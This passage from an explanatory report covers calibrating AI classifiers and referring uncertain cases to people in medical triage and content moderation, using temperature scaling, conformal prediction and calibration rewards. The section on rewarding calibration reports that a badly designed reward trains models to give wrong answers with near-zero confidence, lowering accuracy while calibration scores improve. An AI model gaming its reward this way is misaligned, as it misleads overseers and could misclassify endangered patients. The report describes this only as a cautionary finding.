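(1 − a) × r > a × (1 − f).

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, the law-test students kept 89.2% of the model's correct answers (f = 0.892) and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones (r = 0.475). At the model's accuracy of 60%, their review corrected 19 errors per 100 answers and introduced about 6.5. But if the model had been right on 90% of 1,000 cases, the same rates would correct about 48 errors and introduce 97, raising the total from 100 to about 150. Above an accuracy of about 81%, review at these rates introduces more errors than it corrects. Reviewers who knew that a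 model was usually right would probably overrule it less often, which would introduce fewer errors but leave more of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

This calculation counts all errors equally. If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a review that catches half of the missed emergencies may be worthwhile even if it adds many false alarms. But the reviewers would need to err mostly on the side of caution. In the study by Bean and colleagues, however, people tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were, whether or not they used a chatbot.

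Trained reviewers should do better than members of the public, but expertise does not guarantee it. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors using a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. A hospital therefore needs to measure f and r with its own staff, on cases that include the model's dangerous mistakes.

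The order of the work may also matter. In the Kenyan clinics, where an AI tool reduced errors, clinicians examined the patient themselves, so they could compare the model's warning with their own evidence. A reviewer who sees only a finished answer and its explanation has no such evidence. No experiment described here compared the two arrangements, so the benefit could also come from the clinicians' training or the kind of errors the tool flagged.

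## Methods for correcting confidence and referring cases to people

Most services lack the staff to check every case, so they need a way to choose which labels a person will review. That choice depends on how well the model's confidence scores rank the cases, while the rule for weighing misses against false alarms depends on the probability values. Some methods correct the probabilities without changing the ranking.

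### Temperature scaling

A network's raw score for a label is called a logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before turning the scores into probabilities. It has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so it works even if a provider releases only probabilities. With two labels, only the margin m between their logits matters:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−m/T)).

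A margin of 4 gives a probability of 0.98, and at a temperature of 2 it gives 0.88. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a statistical test from 1958 and describe how developers choose T:

1. Collect labelled cases that the model did not see in training.
2. Record the model's logits or probabilities for each case.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest average log loss on the correct labels.
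4. Use that T for all new cases.

Fitting one number takes little data, but a very small set is risky. If the model happens to get every case right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the procedure pushes the model's confidence toward 100%. Developers can prevent this by keeping T at 1 or above.

In a two-label task, a larger margin gives a larger probability whatever the value of T, so temperature scaling does not change the order in which messages rank as dangerous. A threshold that limits false alarms to 1% might move from 0.98 to 0.88, but the same messages lie above it. Temperature scaling can therefore reduce the expected calibration error (ECE), but it cannot improve recall at a fixed false positive rate. Improving recall at that rate requires a score that orders the cases differently, such as the average of a filter's scores with and without written reasoning, or better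 evidence, such as the explanations that a radiologist wrote for the radiology test.

With three or more labels, changing the temperature can change the order of patients ranked by the model's confidence. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 to the three levels for one patient, and 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01 for another. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.51, so the second patient now has the more confident label. The method does nothing to make the new order better than the old one.

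Scaling can also change decisions if the alarm threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound at a 2% chance of danger. A margin of −4 for "dangerous" means a 1.8% chance, so the alarm doesn't sound. At a temperature of 2, the chance becomes 11.9% and it does. The operator catches more dangerous cases this way but must accept more false alarms, as with a lower threshold.

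Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, measured the effect on Jev, Kev-9B (an open model of the same kind) and Gemma-4-31B. The tasks were sorting requests to a virtual assistant into 150 categories, making workflow decisions such as whether to pay an invoice, and labelling social-science texts.

| Model | Task | ECE as supplied | ECE after fitting T |
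|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Assistant requests | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Jev | Social science | 0.251 | 0.038 |
| Kev-9B | Assistant requests | 0.377 | 0.046 |
| Kev-9B | Social science | 0.138 | 0.029 |
| Gemma-4-31B, token probabilities | Workflow decisions | 0.244 | 0.064 |

Kev-9B's developers supply a temperature of 2.30. On the social-science texts, this cut ECE from 0.295 to 0.138, but on the assistant requests it raised ECE from 0.051 to 0.377. The results differ because the same temperature lowers the top probability further when there are more options. If the top option has a probability of 0.9 and one other has 0.1, a temperature of 2.30 lowers the top probability to 0.72. If 149 others share the 0.1 equally, it falls to 0.13. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) likewise warns that a temperature fitted on one dataset generalises poorly to others, so a hospital should fit its own.

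A useless model can also have a low ECE after scaling. Two small models in the same benchmark ranked yes/no workflow cases worse than chance, and scaling lowered their ECE only by pushing the probabilities of yes and no towards 50% each.

Temperature scaling cannot correct for a change in how common unsafe messages are, because it leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. Platt scaling can, because it fits a constant b as well as a multiplier a: P = 1/(1 + e^(−(am + b))). For a filter trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe messages and used where 1% are unsafe, b should be about −4.6. Platt scaling also keeps the ranking of messages the same, as long as a is positive.

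Both methods depend on correct labels. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) fitted temperatures on items where annotators disagreed. Fitting to the full split of votes instead of the majority label improved Brier scores, by 0.079 on average for language tasks and 0.003 for images. A hospital should therefore record each doctor's label, not only the majority label, for cases like the disputed asthma patient.

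### Referring uncertain cases

Selective classification means accepting the labels a model gives with high confidence and referring the rest to people. In the earlier example of 100 cases, referring the 40 less confident ones catches 14 of the 23 errors and leaves 9 among the 60 accepted, an error rate of 15%. Temperature scaling could lower the model's confidence in the accepted cases from 0.95 towards their accuracy of 0.85, but the same nine errors would remain.

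Reviewers also have to correct the errors they receive. If they did as well as the law-test students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations, they would correct about 7 of the 14 wrong labels and change about 3 of the 26 right labels to wrong ones. About 16 of the original 23 errors would remain, and the reviewers would have added about 3 new ones.

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports a larger test. The model was 71.5% accurate over all cases and 84.4% accurate on the 72.3% of cases that a checking step accepted. The step referred about 861 of the roughly 1,425 errors for review. Referring the same number of cases at random would have caught about 395, so the step was useful. However, about 564 wrong labels still passed without review.

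To choose a threshold, an operator can set a maximum error rate for accepted cases and use past cases to check which thresholds stay within it. With a 5% limit and a threshold chosen on separate data, Rafe and Das could accept 93% of Jev's labels for assistant requests. The accepted labels had an error rate of 4.9%, but the margin of error reached 6.6%, which is above the limit.

They then tried a method designed to keep errors below 5% on new cases of the same kind, with at least 90% probability. They fixed 50 possible thresholds in advance, tested each on held-out cases, corrected for making 50 tests, and chose the lowest threshold that passed. The method accepted only 52.8% of the assistant requests, with an error rate of 0.9%, and 8.3% of the workflow decisions. Noisy labels may partly explain the low figure for workflow decisions. The labels came from another model, and when that model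 answered again, its answers matched them only 73.5% of the time.

An error limit of this kind treats all mistakes alike. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, add a cost for each review, which extends the earlier cost rule. Let R be the cost of a review, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If reviewers are always right, referring a case with probability of danger p is the cheapest choice when

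R/M < p < 1 − R/F.

If a miss counts as a loss of 50, a false alarm as 1 and a review as 0.2, a person should see every case with a danger probability between 0.4% and 80% to minimize expected loss. That includes a "harmless" verdict at 97% confidence, which a threshold on confidence alone might accept. Reviewers' mistakes increase the expected loss from referral and narrow this range. The rule also needs accurate probabilities below 1%, which few evaluations check.

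Cases can also be referred to another model instead of a person. *ConfTriage* (2026) used a general language model to settle 76.5% of lung-nodule cases and sent the rest to a specialist network. According to Rafe and Das, the gain in accuracy over the first model alone is the share of cases referred multiplied by the second model's advantage on those cases. The second model's accuracy on these difficult cases therefore matters more than its overall accuracy. The gain could be small in the radiology test, where models often made the same dangerous mistake.

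### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets out the standard version. For an allowed error rate α:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model has not learned from.
2. Give each one the score s = 1 − P(correct label).
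3. Sort the scores and call the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest q, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new case, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A patient with probabilities of 0.70 for "routine", 0.20 for "urgent" and 0.10 for "emergency" gets the set {routine, urgent}. A service can accept the label when the set contains only one, and refer all other cases to a person.

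The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines as the cases having the same joint probability in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, since a poor model produces larger sets. The argument fails if the new patients differ from the old ones, or if the provider updates the model.

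Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. For example, if 20 of 1,000 patients are emergencies, and the sets contain the right label for 898 of the other patients but only 2 of the emergencies, coverage is exactly 90% even though the sets for 18 emergencies omit the right label. Singh and colleagues found this pattern on 15 tabular datasets, such as fraud and medical data, where coverage of the rare class fell below 1% in the worst case. It also occurs with language models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), coverage of the "unacceptable" label in a language test dropped to zero whenever the allowed error rate exceeded 25%.

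The usual remedy is to calculate a separate q for each label from cases that truly have that label. In the study by Singh and colleagues, this raised coverage of the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points. However, this method needs enough examples of each label. The formula for q requires at least 9 emergencies for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the set must always include "emergency". If 1% of patients are emergencies, finding 99 means labelling about 9,900 cases.

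*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) uses patterns in other labels to estimate thresholds for labels that have no examples for setting one, but its guarantee holds only on average. Patient groups can also have too few examples. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) restored coverage for most high-risk groups in data on Alzheimer's disease, but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 cases for setting the threshold.

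Prediction sets can also achieve good coverage when most of them include every possible outcome. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), coverage was close to 90%, but 72.7% of the sets contained both possible outcomes. Those sets always include the correct answer, so all the errors were among the 27.3% with a single label. At exactly 90% coverage, 37% of those single-label predictions would be wrong. A service that referred the two-label cases to people and trusted the rest would be acting on very unreliable predictions, despite the coverage guarantee.

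### Rewarding calibration during training

Developers who can retrain a model can reward it for accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = y − (q − y)².

The squared term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting that answer's true probability of being right.

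The table shows Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The last two columns are averages over other kinds of questions.

| Model and reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other questions | ECE, other questions |
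|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 55.6% | 0.42 | 51.4% | 0.34 |
| Right answers only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

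The Brier reward greatly improved calibration while barely reducing accuracy. Unlike temperature scaling, it also improved the ranking. On the questions that Damani and colleagues trained on, AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the model rewarded only for right answers. With RL-ARC, the model also states its confidence in its reasoning. The method penalises high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer and, when the answer is right, any gap between confidence in the reasoning and confidence in the answer. It helped most on unfamiliar questions, but an ECE of 0.17 is still too high for a cost rule.

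A hospital using a closed model could train a separate classifier to predict which of the model's answers are wrong. Damani and colleagues trained such a classifier for the model rewarded only for right answers. On familiar questions, the classifier had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, nearly as good as retraining. On unfamiliar questions, its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the retrained model.

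A badly designed reward can train a model to give wrong answers with near-zero confidence instead of its best guess. If log loss replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a wrong answer with near-zero confidence earns about 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that this happens in practice in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Compared with rewarding only right answers, adding a Brier term with double weight lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones. With the normal weight, accuracy hardly changed. A triage model trained with the wrong reward could therefore learn to misclassify difficult patients while its ECE improved.

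These experiments tested models of at most 8 billion parameters on general questions, not on triage or moderation. The reward also weights every mistake equally, so the few wrong "harmless" verdicts get no extra weight.

### Quoting evidence from the text

A simpler approach, which requires only a different prompt, is to ask the model to quote the words that support its label. *Improving Large Language Model Confidence Estimates using Extractive Rationales for Classification* (Dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2025) tested this on 3,000 tweets about disasters, which models sorted into five types of humanitarian information. In one version, GPT-4o-mini quoted the relevant phrases, chose a label, and then gave its confidence in reply to a second prompt that included the quotation. ECE was 0.035, compared with 0.069 without quotations, and accuracy was almost unchanged. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE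 fell only from 0.050 to 0.041.

The content of the quotation mattered, since replacing it with unrelated phrases from the tweet raised GPT-4o-mini's ECE to 0.074. The researchers did not report whether quotations made confidence scores better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so the value of quotations for referral is unknown.

The method may also work least well for the most dangerous mistakes. Dela Cruz and colleagues left out the label "not humanitarian" partly because models tended to quote the whole tweet to support it. "Harmless" and "not urgent" are similar because the evidence for them is mostly the absence of warning signs, which a model cannot quote.

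### Testing whether models abstain

Abstention tests include cases that a model should decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) showed that language models have difficulty abstaining when they should and that reasoning training often makes this worse, as Damani and colleagues report.

A newer result supports the same conclusion. Rafe and Das added 200 requests that fitted none of the 150 assistant categories, along with the option "out of scope". Qwen3.6-27B chose that option for 88.0% of the added requests when it answered directly and 66.5% when it reasoned first. Gemma-4-31B chose it for 71.5% and Jev for 58.5%, while several smaller models chose it for at most 16.5%. Jev wrongly chose it for only 0.3% of ordinary requests. The error rate on ordinary requests matters too, because a model that always chose "out of scope" would get a perfect score on the added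 ones.

Confidence alone was a worse safeguard. Without the extra option, Jev still accepted 31.0% of out-of-scope requests at a threshold that kept its errors on ordinary requests near 5%. With both the option and a threshold, it accepted 19.5% of out-of-scope requests and still handled 92.5% of ordinary ones.

In medicine, experts may not agree on when a model should abstain. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician labeled 6 of 16 sampled cases "deferred", while the model deferred in 4 of all 60. The sample was not random, so the rates are not comparable, but individual cases show the disagreement. In one, the model chose the triage level that the benchmark counted as correct, but the clinician thought it was too early to choose any level.

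### What a local validation should report

A hospital or platform needs results from its own cases, collected after it has finalized the prompt, model version and threshold.

1. Errors by severity. Undertriage can delay urgent care, while overtriage mainly uses up resources, as *CRS-Triage* (2026) notes, so the report should show how often each correct level received each wrong one. *CURA* (2026) gives a useful figure for referral systems, the number of missed events per 1,000 patients whom the model handles without review. The report also needs the number of emergencies tested. If a model misses none of 60, its true miss rate could still be almost 5%.

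2. Recall at the chosen threshold. This should come from different cases than those used to set the threshold. Beside it belong the false alarms and referrals that staff can expect each day, calculated with the local share of dangerous cases.

3. Calibration in the relevant range. If the alarm should sound at a 2% chance of danger, the report should compare predicted and actual danger among cases just below and just above 2%. Among 1,000 cases with a true risk of 1%, the number of dangerous ones will usually be between 4 and 16. A test of that size can just distinguish 1% from 2%, and a test of 100 cases cannot.

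4. Stability under rewording. Evaluators should first repeat identical requests to measure random variation, then reword the question and rename the options. Rafe and Das kept the descriptions of two options the same but swapped their names, "yes" and "no". This changed 50.5% of Jev's answers to yes/no workflow questions, compared with 1.3% when they repeated the same request. With neutral names such as 0 and 1, at most 2.8% of answers differed from those with the normal names. The report should give undertriage separately for each wording, because in the triage experiments it varied far more between formats than overall accuracy did.
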